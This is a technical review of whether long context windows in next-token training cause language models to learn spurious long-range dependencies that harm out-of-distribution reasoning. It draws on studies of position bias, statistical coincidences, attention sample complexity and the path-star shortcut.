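# Spurious long-range dependencies in next-token training and their effect on reasoning outside the training distribution

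## What is a spurious long-range dependency, and why might it damage reasoning?

A spurious long-range dependency is a statistical link between a word and something much earlier in the same text that helps a language model predict its training data but does not hold when the data change. Models can learn such links because training favours any pattern that makes the next word easier to predict. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argued that training on long stretches of text makes this more likely, and that the resulting reasoning works on familiar problems but fails on unfamiliar ones. So far, researchers have mostly tested parts of this argument separately.

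### Next-token training and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, next-token training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the true token xₜ given the true tokens before it. The next-token loss is the same sum with its sign reversed. A true token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss depends only on these probabilities and not on how the model arrives at them, so a correct calculation and a lucky association count the same if they assign the same probability to the true token.

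The context window is the number of preceding tokens that the model can use. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers often trained early models of the current type with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that one-million-token windows had become generally available for two of Anthropic's models.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. At each position, the model scores every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gathers information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The scores depend on content, so a token 50,000 places back can in principle receive as much weight as the previous word. Older recurrent networks had to carry information forward one step at a time and tended to lose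 it on the way. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that correlations in the training data are enough to make a next-token model use its context, whatever its architecture. It does not establish how the model will use contexts unlike its training data.

### Genuine and spurious dependencies

Suppose a novel names the heroine's brother Tobias on page 3. On page 90 the text reads "she wrote to her brother", and the next word is "Tobias". The two uses of the name are tens of thousands of tokens apart, but the dependency between them is genuine because it holds in any story that names a character and keeps to the name.

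Suppose a website publishes arithmetic worksheets headed "Sheet A" or "Sheet B", and the last answer on every B sheet in the training data is 12. A model can predict that "12" from the letter in the header, several hundred tokens back, without using the problem. On another site's worksheets, the letter is unrelated to the answer.

A distant token xₛ helps predict xₜ in the training data if P_train(xₜ | xₛ) differs from P_train(xₜ). The dependency is spurious if P_new(xₜ | xₛ), the probability in new data, differs from P_train(xₜ | xₛ). So whether a dependency is spurious depends on how the data changes.

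The worksheet also shows why such a dependency might damage reasoning. The header helps only a model that cannot yet add. Once that model relies on the header, its loss on those final answers is close to zero, so those examples do little to train it to add.

### Three cases that share a name

The phrase "spurious correlation" covers at least three situations in this literature, and they respond differently to more data.

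The simplest case is a coincidence in a finite sample. Perhaps the website picks its problems at random, and the training data contain only four B sheets, which all happen to end in 12. More sheets from the same site would make the link disappear, and a test on sheets held back from training would expose it.

A regularity of the corpus passes both of those checks. If the site's software always ends B sheets with 12, more sheets from that site only confirm the pattern, and the problem appears when the model is given worksheets from somewhere else. Han and colleagues give an example from programming, based on earlier tests by Wu and colleagues. Python code counts the positions in a list from 0, and many models still count from 0 when told to write Python as if counting started from 1. The regularity is real, but it no longer holds under that instruction. The example doesn't fit neatly with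 a worry about long contexts, however, because the instruction is in the context and the model makes too little use of it.

The remaining case comes from teacher forcing, the practice of training a model on the true earlier part of an answer instead of its own output. For example, each training text might describe a maze and then list the turns of the correct route. Given the true first nine turns, the tenth is often just the only way forward, so a model can learn to follow corridors without learning to plan a route. When it later has to write the whole route by itself, it guesses at the first real junction and, when it guesses wrong, follows the wrong corridor. Training on more mazes does not help, because following corridors gives the right answer on the later turns in all of them. Unlike the worksheet header, the corridor rule still holds in new mazes, but the model now has to supply the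 earlier turns itself.

### The hypothesis of Han and colleagues

The published version of the paper, *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. Its broader complaint is that current models mix up what they know with how they reason. The claim about context windows is one part of that, and it works as a chain of three links:

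1. Exposure: a longer context window offers a model more spurious correlations between earlier and later tokens.
2. Learning: a model that minimises the next-token loss takes up those correlations.
3. Transfer: reasoning that rests on them carries over badly to new problems.

Han and colleagues use a stream of sums, "5+3=8; 2+1=3; ... 4+7=11", to explain how a model can lower its loss without understanding. They suggest that the model might learn that the character after "+" and a number is "+", though they presumably meant "=", since the sums contain no such pattern. With that correction, the point is sound. In "5+3=8;" the format determines the "=" and the semicolon, and only the "8" requires addition. A model can therefore predict a fair share of the characters correctly without knowing what a sum is.

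The addition example doesn't fully illustrate the hypothesis. The pattern spans only two or three characters, so it fits in even the smallest context window in use. It also doesn't change the loss on the "8", so the model is still under pressure to learn addition. A long-range version might be a page that repeats its sums. When "5+3=" appears again 2,000 tokens later, the model can copy the earlier answer. A longer context window gives the model more earlier answers to copy, but copying doesn't help with a sum that hasn't yet appeared on the page.

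The experiments in the paper address other parts of the argument. Han and colleagues tested existing models on small tasks in two obscure programming languages, and compared training by reward with training on human examples. Neither the main text nor the appendices report an experiment that varies a language model's context window. In one of the programming tests, they raised the number of worked examples in the prompt from one to ten, but this only lengthened the input to an already trained model.

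For the exposure link they rely on other people's work, namely the "lost in the middle" finding and psychological research on working memory.

### "Lost in the middle" as evidence

Liu and colleagues gave models a question together with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position in the list. Accuracy was highest when that passage came at the start or the end, and lower in between. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could fall by more than 20% depending on the position. With 20 or 30 passages, the model's worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

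Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long contexts make models overly sensitive to a token's position and less reliant on a reasoning process that transfers. But a bias towards certain positions is not in itself a spurious dependency, in which a distant token influences a prediction when it should not. In Liu and colleagues' test, the model lacks a genuine dependency because it fails to use a distant passage that is relevant to the prediction. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) also points out that "the middle being hard to use does not mean it is unused".

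The two could still be connected. If the middles of training documents seldom helped to predict what came next, a model might learn to give little weight to the middle of any text. That habit would come from a regularity in the corpus that doesn't hold in the question-answering task. However, other causes produce the same curve.

One of them is architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape in transformers with random weights, before any training. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so the token at position i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each token before it. Let x be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. After H layers of even attention, the token's influence on the final output is

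ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every position in the text has the same influence on the final output. With two layers, the influence is 4.6 at a point 1% of the way into the text, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at the 90% mark, because information from early tokens can reach the end by many more routes. Residual connections, which carry each position's own signal past the attention step, add a spike at the last token, so the curve of influence by position is a lopsided U. The formula matched measurements on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with a rank correlation of 0.99, and the trained model kept the same broad shape. Chowdhury measured how strongly the output responds to small changes at each position, and does not claim that this is the same as accuracy at finding facts.

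*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account, in which the one-way flow of attention favours early tokens, while residual connections and common ways of encoding position favour recent ones. Its predictions were close to the measured influence of tokens across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Chowdhury's result is clearer evidence that the bias can exist before training, because this paper took some of its quantities from trained models.

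Training can produce the curve too, without any coincidences for the model to exploit. In another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin at its start, while models that had to recall only the last one to seven items did better on the most recent. When GPT-2 models had to do both, their accuracy became U-shaped. The order of the nouns was random, so no noun predicted another, and the models had adapted to what the tasks required. Han and colleagues could still be partly right, since a preference for recent items that suits one set of tasks may be wrong for the next. But that preference would be a habit about positions rather than a false link between particular tokens.

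If long training windows caused the bias, models with longer windows should show more of it. Liu and colleagues compared the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo with a version whose window was four times as long, and the two curves were nearly identical on inputs that fitted both. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, extended the window of a Tencent model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with 200 billion tokens of further training, three quarters of it on long documents. The weakness in the middle eased as training went on. They had no comparison model with the same amount of further training on short texts, so the improvement may have come partly from the extra training itself, but the hypothesis predicts that the weakness would get worse.

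The effect has also shrunk while context windows have grown. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test in English with 20 documents and found a gap between the best and worst positions of 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still showed a slight U-shape, and models that reason at length before answering performed more evenly across positions. Part of the drop since 2023 may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues filled the list with random documents, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly used passages that a search system ranked as relevant to the question. A Google study, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no such effect for simple factual questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash, even close to the limit of its window.

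### Working memory as evidence

Han and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that memory limits can help a learner. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Elman trained small networks on sentences with embedded clauses, and they learned the task only when they began with severe memory limits. Elissa Newport's "less is more" hypothesis makes a related claim about children. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) lists evidence for it, including findings that adults learn artificial languages better after simplified input and that children, unlike adults, tend to turn inconsistent input into regular rules. The usual explanation is that a small memory directs the learner to nearby patterns and forces it to group words into larger units. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) applies this explanation to the length of training texts. Han and colleagues also cite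 papers by George Miller and Nelson Cowan that estimate how many items people can hold in mind, but the existence of a limit does not show that it improves reasoning.

Elman's networks started with a small memory that later grew, whereas Han and colleagues want the model to keep reasoning within a small window and get whatever else it needs from an external memory. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) is a closer test of a lasting limit. Thamma and Heilbron trained small transformers on 10 million words, roughly what a young child hears, and made attention fade with distance. The models did slightly worse when fading began immediately, but when the most recent three to seven words stayed intact and only older words faded, they predicted text better and scored higher on a grammar test. So a bias towards recent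 words can help a small model learn a language from little data. The study did not test reasoning or check whether the gain came from avoiding spurious dependencies.

### What evidence each link would need

A problem is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data or has different statistics. Out-of-distribution reasoning means solving such a problem with a procedure that the training data illustrated, as when a model trained only on three-digit addition adds two nine-digit numbers. New three-digit problems from the same source would not count, because a shortcut that works on the training problems may work on them too.

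To show that a wider context window exposes a model to more spurious dependencies, a researcher would widen the window while keeping the corpus fixed, then count the distant tokens that help predict the training text but not text from other sources. A wider window also adds genuine dependencies, so the researcher would need to compare the two counts.

To test whether a model learns the dependency, a researcher needs models that differ only in the context window used during training. The researcher then changes only one distant token in the input, such as the letter in the worksheet header. If the prediction changes in line with the pattern in the training data, the model has learned the dependency. A large attention weight on that token is weaker evidence, because later layers can discard the information attention gathers.

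Testing the transfer link requires giving the same models out-of-distribution problems. If the link holds, the short-window model should do better on these problems, while both models should perform equally well on familiar ones. Removing the spurious dependency from the long-window model should then close most of the gap. This step is needed because something else that changes with the window, such as how often training splits a document, might also cause the gap.

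## Why would a longer context offer more accidental patterns to learn?

Han and colleagues argue that a longer context exposes a model to more accidental patterns. One reason is that every token in the context window is a candidate for predicting the next one, so a longer window contains more candidates that match the target by chance. But the number of candidates usually matters much less than the number of training examples.

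### The largest coincidence among many candidates

Suppose there are n examples of a target and p candidate predictors, none of which has anything to do with the target. In a finite sample, each candidate will still show some correlation with it. These accidental correlations spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.03 when n is 1,000. The probability that a given candidate lands more than z standard deviations from zero shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2). Among p candidates, the most extreme one therefore sits near the point where p × exp(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln p). The largest accidental correlation is then about

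r_max ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

In *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015), Fan, Shao and Zhou derived a more precise version, n × r_max² ≈ 2 ln p − ln ln p. The extra term lowers the values given below by less than a tenth.

| Candidates | p | r_max, n = 1,000 | r_max, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in a 512-token window | 512 | 0.11 | 0.0035 |
| Positions in a 32,768-token window | 32,768 | 0.14 | 0.0046 |
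| Pairs of positions in a 32,768-token window | about 537 million | 0.20 | 0.0063 |

Making the window 64 times as long raises the largest coincidence by only about 30%. Including pairs of positions raises it further, because each pair adds a candidate pattern, such as "the header has a B and the page number is even". Including triples would raise it to 0.24. Training on a thousand times more examples divides every value by about 32.

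These correlations change the loss only slightly. For a yes-or-no target, a predictor with a small correlation r lowers the average training loss by about r²/2, which is ln p / n for the strongest accidental correlation. With 32,768 positions (p) and 1,000 examples (n), that is 0.01 per example. On new examples from the same source, the learned correlation raises the loss by a similar amount because it was accidental.

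A model can also add up many weak coincidences. Fan and colleagues showed that the best weighted sum of s unrelated predictors has an r² about s times as large as that of the best single predictor. A weighted sum of ten tokens chosen from 32,768 positions could therefore reach a correlation above 0.4 over 1,000 examples. In a genetics example, they tried to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of these, and their weighted sum had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's activity. Fan and colleagues asked whether this was better than chance, since the best 25 of so many unrelated measurements can also fit 90 people very closely.

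The simple formula assumes that the candidates are independent, but the words of a text are related to one another. This may not matter much. When Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 predictors and made half of them strongly correlated with each other, the largest coincidences changed only a little.

### Why coincidences survive in rare contexts

In a language model, n is the number of times the same kind of choice appears in training, not the size of the corpus. For the choice between "is" and "are", n is very large. For the word that follows a certain surname in a certain type of legal notice, n might be 50, and then the most correlated of 32,768 unrelated positions has a correlation of about 0.6 with the target. So purely coincidental correlations should survive training mainly in rare contexts.

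For rare words, the formula underestimates the largest accidental correlation. As Fan and colleagues point out, it requires data in which extreme values are very unlikely, and a word that is absent from almost every example doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose the target word occurs in exactly two of 1,000 examples, a pair that can be chosen in 499,500 ways. If a million candidates, each a particular word at a particular distant position, also occur in exactly two examples, about two of them will occur in the same two examples as the target by chance. Their correlation with the target is 1, whereas the formula predicts a maximum of 0.17.

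With only about 30 such words per position, a 32,768-token window supplies a million candidates. A 512-token window supplies about 16,000, with about a 3% chance of even one perfect match. So for rare words, the number of perfect coincidences grows in proportion to the window, which supports the exposure link more strongly than the table does. However, more data quickly removes these matches. If each word occurs three times instead of twice, the number of possible arrangements rises from half a million to 166 million.

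### Sampling noise also hides genuine dependencies

Real correlations between tokens weaken with distance, while the noise in estimating them depends only on the amount of data. If the real correlation falls with distance d as d^(−β), and the noise falls with the number of training tokens N as 1/√N, the two are equal at a distance of

d* ∝ N^(1/(2β))

Beyond the distance d*, a model cannot distinguish a real link from noise. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) proposed this limit for real text and measured β at about 1.4. With that value, doubling the usable distance takes about seven times as much data.

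In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues used the idea to predict, from the statistics of the text alone, how fast the loss falls as the training data grow. They trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of two collections, short stories written by OpenAI models and Wikipedia articles, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports a similar order within a single training run, with the model learning short-range information first and longer-range correlations later.

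This makes the exposure link more precise. If the window grows while the amount of data stays the same, it eventually adds positions where genuine links are too weak to detect but coincidences are as strong as anywhere else. However, this does not show that the added positions do harm. The loss formula of Cagnetta and colleagues has no term that rises with the window, so context that the model cannot use does not increase the predicted loss. Their measurements also matched the prediction best at the larger window sizes.

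### How easily attention fits a coincidence

A coincidence in the data affects a model only if the model can represent it and training finds it. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) studied the first condition in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. They proved that, for attention with weights of limited size, sample complexity grows only with the logarithm of the context length T. Sample complexity is the number of examples a model needs before its performance on the training data becomes a reliable guide to its performance on new data from the same source.

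The proof counts how many meaningfully different functions the model can represent. Attention scores every position with the same parameters, so a longer window adds no scoring parameters. Because the attention weights sum to one, slightly shifting the scores changes the output by an amount that depends on the largest single shift, not on the total over all T positions. Context length enters the count only because the count has to cover all m × T tokens in the m examples, which contributes a factor of log(mT).

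Edelman and colleagues also tested this on random strings of bits. The label was 1 if three hidden positions all held a 1, and 0 otherwise. A string of 400 bits has 10.6 million possible triples of positions. With 100 examples, a transformer fitted the training labels without finding the rule, but with 200 it learned the rule. The number of examples it needed grew more slowly than the length of the string. The experiment is close to a small-scale version of the counting argument, since a modest increase in data ruled out millions of accidental alternatives.

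Real language models may not meet the theorem's conditions:

- The sizes of the weights and token vectors must stay below a fixed limit, which ordinary training does not guarantee.
- The vectors that encode position must be fixed in advance. If the model learns a separate vector for each position, the required number of examples can grow in proportion to T.
- The bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers unless the weight matrices are small.

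*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures on a task where each answer depends on q tokens whose positions are given in the input. A one-layer transformer needs at least q attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel) for this task. With enough heads, the number of training examples it needs is almost independent of the sequence length. For recurrent networks, that number grows as a power of the length, and for plain feedforward networks, which have no attention, it grows at least in proportion to the length. The task is easier than language in one respect, because ordinary text rarely indicates which earlier words matter. The analysis also does not account for the difficulty of finding the right weights.

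That difficulty matters for combinations of tokens. In another test by Edelman and colleagues, the label was the parity of a few hidden bits (whether the number of 1s was odd or even). A single bit gives no information about the parity, so finding one of the hidden bits doesn't improve predictions. For a parity of s bits hidden among T positions, methods that learn from averages over batches of examples need on the order of T^s steps, which is about a billion for a pair among 32,768 positions. So although pairs offer larger coincidences than single tokens, training may never find most of them. Transformers did, however, learn parities of three bits in strings of 10 to 20 bits, with accuracy jumping suddenly from chance to perfect.

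### How many distant tokens a prediction uses

In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 64-token stretches of ordinary web text and then adapted it to handle 128 tokens. The additional 64 tokens lowered its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 17.59 to 14.74, which is a drop in loss of about 0.18 per token.

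For each test passage, Golowich and colleagues left out the far tokens one at a time and noted which five omissions hurt the prediction most. They then gave the model only those five tokens and the 64 most recent ones. Its loss was roughly the same as with all 128. The results were similar for a model trained on 128 tokens from the start, and when one model chose the five tokens and the other made the prediction. They concluded that the pattern may be a property of the text more than of any particular model.

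"Far" here means only about 64 to 128 tokens back, so the result may not hold for windows of many thousands of tokens. Golowich and colleagues also used the true next word to choose the best five tokens. This is itself a search for chance matches, and five tokens chosen without knowing the next word might recover less of the gain.

If the result does extend to long windows, it is mixed evidence for the exposure link. Nearly all the positions that a longer window adds would carry no useful information about the next token, so any correlation between them and it would be a coincidence. But a model that has learned to pick out a few relevant tokens can also ignore the rest. Golowich and colleagues found signs of this in transformers trained to compute the parity of marked bits in sequences of up to 50 tokens. When training used at most eight marked bits, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on sequences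 of up to 500 tokens, so the extra irrelevant tokens did little harm. Accuracy fell quickly when the test sequences had more marked bits than the training sequences.

Neither experiment shows whether a model's dependence on those few tokens is genuine or spurious. In the arithmetic worksheets where every B sheet ends in 12, for example, the letter in the header could easily be one of the five tokens the model relies on.

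### Why the best window depends on the amount of data

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, argued that a window can be too long even when all the text in it is relevant. They split the average next-token loss of a model with window length l into two parts:

H(P, Q_l) = H(P, P_l) + KL(P_l, Q_l)

Here P is the true distribution of the text and Q_l is the trained model. P_l is an ideal predictor that gives each next token its true probability given the last l tokens. H(P, P_l) is the loss of this ideal predictor. KL(P_l, Q_l), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's extra loss from predicting different probabilities than P_l. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The equation follows from writing −log Q_l as −log P_l + log(P_l/Q_l) and averaging over the text.

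The ideal loss falls as the window grows, because an ideal predictor can ignore context that doesn't help. Shi and colleagues estimated this loss with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found that it closely followed C₀ + C/l^γ, where l is the context length. To check the curve on text outside the models' training data, they collected passages with enough obscene words that Meta's filters would have excluded them. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form and found γ to be 0.325 for the short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. At those values, each doubling of the context removes about 20% of the loss that more context could still remove for the stories, and about 17% for Wikipedia.

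According to Shi and colleagues, the divergence rises as the window gets longer. Longer contexts can differ from one another in more independent ways, so the nearest similar example in the training data tends to be further away. If contexts vary in k independent ways, the distance to the nearest of D examples shrinks roughly as D^(−1/k), so halving it takes about 2^k times as many examples. A longer window also lowers the ideal loss, and the best window length balances the two effects. If lengthening the window lowers the ideal loss by 0.03 but adds 0.05 to the divergence, the model's predictions get worse. More data reduces the divergence, so the best window becomes longer.

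To test this, Shi and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 to 750 million tokens of web pages, varying the window length and using only documents longer than the longest window. Each amount of data had a best window length, beyond which the loss on held-out text rose, and this length increased with the amount of data. The result supports their prediction at a small scale, though larger models with far more data could behave differently. It is also hard to reconcile with the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which unused context is harmless. The two groups used different texts and training settings, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement.

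Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic task with over 500 input bits, most of which were irrelevant to most questions. However, they used a feedforward network, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that this architecture needs proportionally more examples as inputs get longer. The result is therefore weak evidence about transformers.

They also varied how much of a long input an already trained model could see. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about one paragraph in a 16,000-token input, its accuracy peaked when it could see about the nearest 6,000 tokens. Most of Alibaba's Qwen3 models also did best at an intermediate length on similar document questions and on two tasks that asked for the most common words in the input. But they kept improving with more context when they had to track the values of variables. These tests show that additional context can distract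 a model, but not whether a long training window caused the distraction, because the training window did not vary.

### Why "harder to approximate" does not mean "spurious"

A larger divergence can come from fitted coincidences or from a genuine dependency that the model has missed. In the novel that names the heroine's brother Tobias on page 3, a model whose window reaches back that far may still give "Tobias" a low probability on page 90. The divergence at that point is then large, even though there is no spurious dependency. Undertrained position vectors could also raise the divergence.

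The training loss would help separate these causes. A fitted coincidence lowers the loss on the training text and raises it on held-out text, while a missed dependency leaves both high. When Shi and colleagues compared window lengths, they reported the loss on held-out text, which cannot distinguish between the two causes.

Their held-out text also came from the same source as the training text, so the ideal predictor uses any regularity in the corpus. If every B sheet on the worksheet site ends in 12, the ideal predictor for that site uses the letter in the header to predict the 12. A model that learns to do the same diverges less from the ideal predictor.

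## Can next-token training reward a shortcut even with unlimited data?

More data removes most accidental patterns, but it cannot expose a shortcut that gives the right answer in every training example. Teacher forcing can create such shortcuts, because the true earlier part of an answer often reveals the next token. The clearest demonstration is a small path-finding puzzle on a graph. Researchers training robots by imitation found a similar problem some years earlier, when they gave robots a record of past actions.

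### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a minimal task in which a model has to work out a later token before it can write an earlier one. A path-star graph has a start node with d arms of equal length. The model receives the graph, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write out the arm that ends at the goal. With two arms, the graph might look like this:

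```
      3 → 9 → 4
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      5 → 1 → 8
```

The model does not receive the drawing. It receives the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→1, 7→5, 3→9; start 7, goal 8

The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 3 or 5. This is easy if the model reads the arm backwards from 8, because the only edge into 8 comes from 1, the only edge into 1 comes from 5, and 5 is next to the start.

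Under teacher forcing, however, the model receives the true earlier nodes each time it predicts the next one:

| Node to predict | True answer so far | What is enough to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Trace the arm back from the goal |
| 1 | 7, 5 | Find the edge that starts at 5 |
| 8 | 7, 5, 1 | Find the edge that starts at 1 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the one-edge lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The lookup is correct in every graph, so a model could fit the later nodes this way even with infinite training data. Its loss on those nodes would then be zero, and it could learn to search only from its loss on the first node after the start.

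A model that guesses among d arms keeps a loss of ln d on that first node however much data it trains on. This loss is 0.69 for two arms and 2.3 for ten, whereas a model that searches correctly has a loss of zero. The training objective therefore still favours the search over the shortcut, but training may never produce a model that searches.

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain this with a counting argument. Suppose tracing an arm back takes four steps, and for each step the model could learn any of ten operations, such as "find this node in the list and output the node before it". That makes 10,000 combinations, and only one of them predicts the first node better than chance. Getting three of the four steps right doesn't improve the prediction, just as finding one hidden bit doesn't help in the parity tasks of the previous section. If the model instead had to produce the whole arm from the graph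 alone, it could first learn to find the node just before the goal, which takes a single step, and build on that. The argument assumes the model has to learn each step separately. A model that tends to reuse one operation for every step has far fewer combinations to try.

### What the models learned

For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99, and tested on new graphs of the same shape. They trained GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, from random weights, and GPT-2 large, a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on web text. They also trained Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, to check that the failure was not specific to transformers. They trained the models until they fitted the training graphs perfectly, for up to 500 passes through the data, although the models struggled to fit graphs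 with 20 arms perfectly.

The percentages below are for GPT-2 large. The number of nodes in an arm includes the start.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
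| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the other two models also stayed close to the chance accuracy of 1/d on graphs with up to ten arms. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same accuracy.

To test whether the models had learned the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model a random neighbour of the start as the first node and let it continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

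This differs from the more familiar criticism that small errors accumulate as a model writes. For example, a model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. In the path-star task, the model fails at the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed even arms of 40 nodes with little loss of accuracy.

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing the true answer in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. With this training, GPT-2 large solved most of the graphs and learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it worked backwards. But GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. Training was also much harder, and in most of the failures the model could not fit even the training graphs.

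Path reversal keeps teacher forcing but trains the model to write the answer from the goal to the start. Only one edge leads into each node, so the one-edge lookup becomes the correct method. All three models became nearly perfect, except that GPT-Mini and Mamba still failed with 20 arms.

In another test, GPT-2 large was trained to predict only the first node. It scored 50.2% with two arms of five nodes and 10.4% with ten arms. The first node is hard to learn by itself, and the lookup removes training signal that the rest of the arm could have provided. The lookup probably does not interfere with learning the first node directly.

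### A shortcut between neighbouring tokens

The path-star task supports the learning link in Han and colleagues' argument, the claim that a model can lower its loss with a shortcut and miss the intended computation. It gives little support to the exposure link, because the harmful dependency in this task is short. The shortcut relies on the answer token immediately before the target and one edge from the list. The model misses the long, useful dependency between the first node and the goal, which runs through several edges scattered across the prompt.

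The edge list for ten arms of five nodes takes about 120 tokens, which fits easily in even an early context window, so length is not the obstacle either. A window too short to hold the list would hide edges the model needs but leave the previous node in view.

The task also provides little evidence about the transfer link, because the models fail on new graphs from the same source as the training graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan contrast this with the shortcuts that other researchers describe, which usually fail only when the problems change, for example when the numbers in a multiplication get longer. The problems also stay the same in the maze example in the first section.

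Whether ordinary text causes the same failure is an open question. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, but did not test, that it might affect stories with a plot twist. A model could learn to predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory already on the page, and never learn that a writer has to plan the backstory before the conflict. They also trained a small transformer on three-digit addition. It learned in fewer steps with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and in fewer still when the digits of the sum came in reverse order. The leading digits of a sum carry some information about the later ones, so a milder form of the same shortcut may exist in arithmetic.

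### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested whether the failure came from too little data. Eight-layer transformers trained on 100 million examples from continuously generated graphs still could not solve graphs with only nine nodes. This is the most direct evidence that more data of the same kind does not remove the problem.

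Several small changes to the training did remove it, at least on small graphs:

- **Token masking.** Training hides or replaces some of the true answer nodes in the input. If it hides the 5 in the example, the model cannot look up 1 from it and has to trace the arm back from 8.
- **Predicting several future tokens.** At each step, the model has to rank all the remaining nodes of the answer above the other nodes, with the nearest ones first.
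- **Branching graphs.** The model trains on a type of tree, in which some nodes along the route also branch, and the test uses path-star graphs.
- **More general questions.** The prompt names any node on the correct arm instead of always naming the last one.
- **Mixed lengths.** Some training graphs have shorter arms than others.

With the last two changes, the model still receives the true earlier nodes and all the edges, so it can still use the one-edge lookup. The lookup therefore cannot be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the model needs practice on easier versions of the same search. The original task contains only the hardest version. In the example graph, if the prompt names 5, the first node is the named node itself. If it names 1, the model has to trace back one edge, and if it names 8, it has to trace back two.

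Other results suggest that the difficulty lies in following an arm rather than choosing one. In one experiment, the model first had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs. It learned which nodes were first and which were last, but in 76 of 80 runs it could not match them up and so did not learn to solve the task. Matching them requires following an arm from one end to the other, but not choosing between arms. The task also became easier when the edges of each arm appeared in order. This kind of transformer passes information only from earlier to later positions, so a shuffled list requires different operations depending on which of two edges comes first.

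Frydenlund concludes that the broader claim against next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". That seems right for short searches, since ordinary text contains problems of many lengths and rarely includes only the hardest version. But every fix worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the study tested at most five arms and 15 nodes per arm. Some fixes were also fragile. For example, with the original fixed dataset and 100 node numbers, training on more general questions succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

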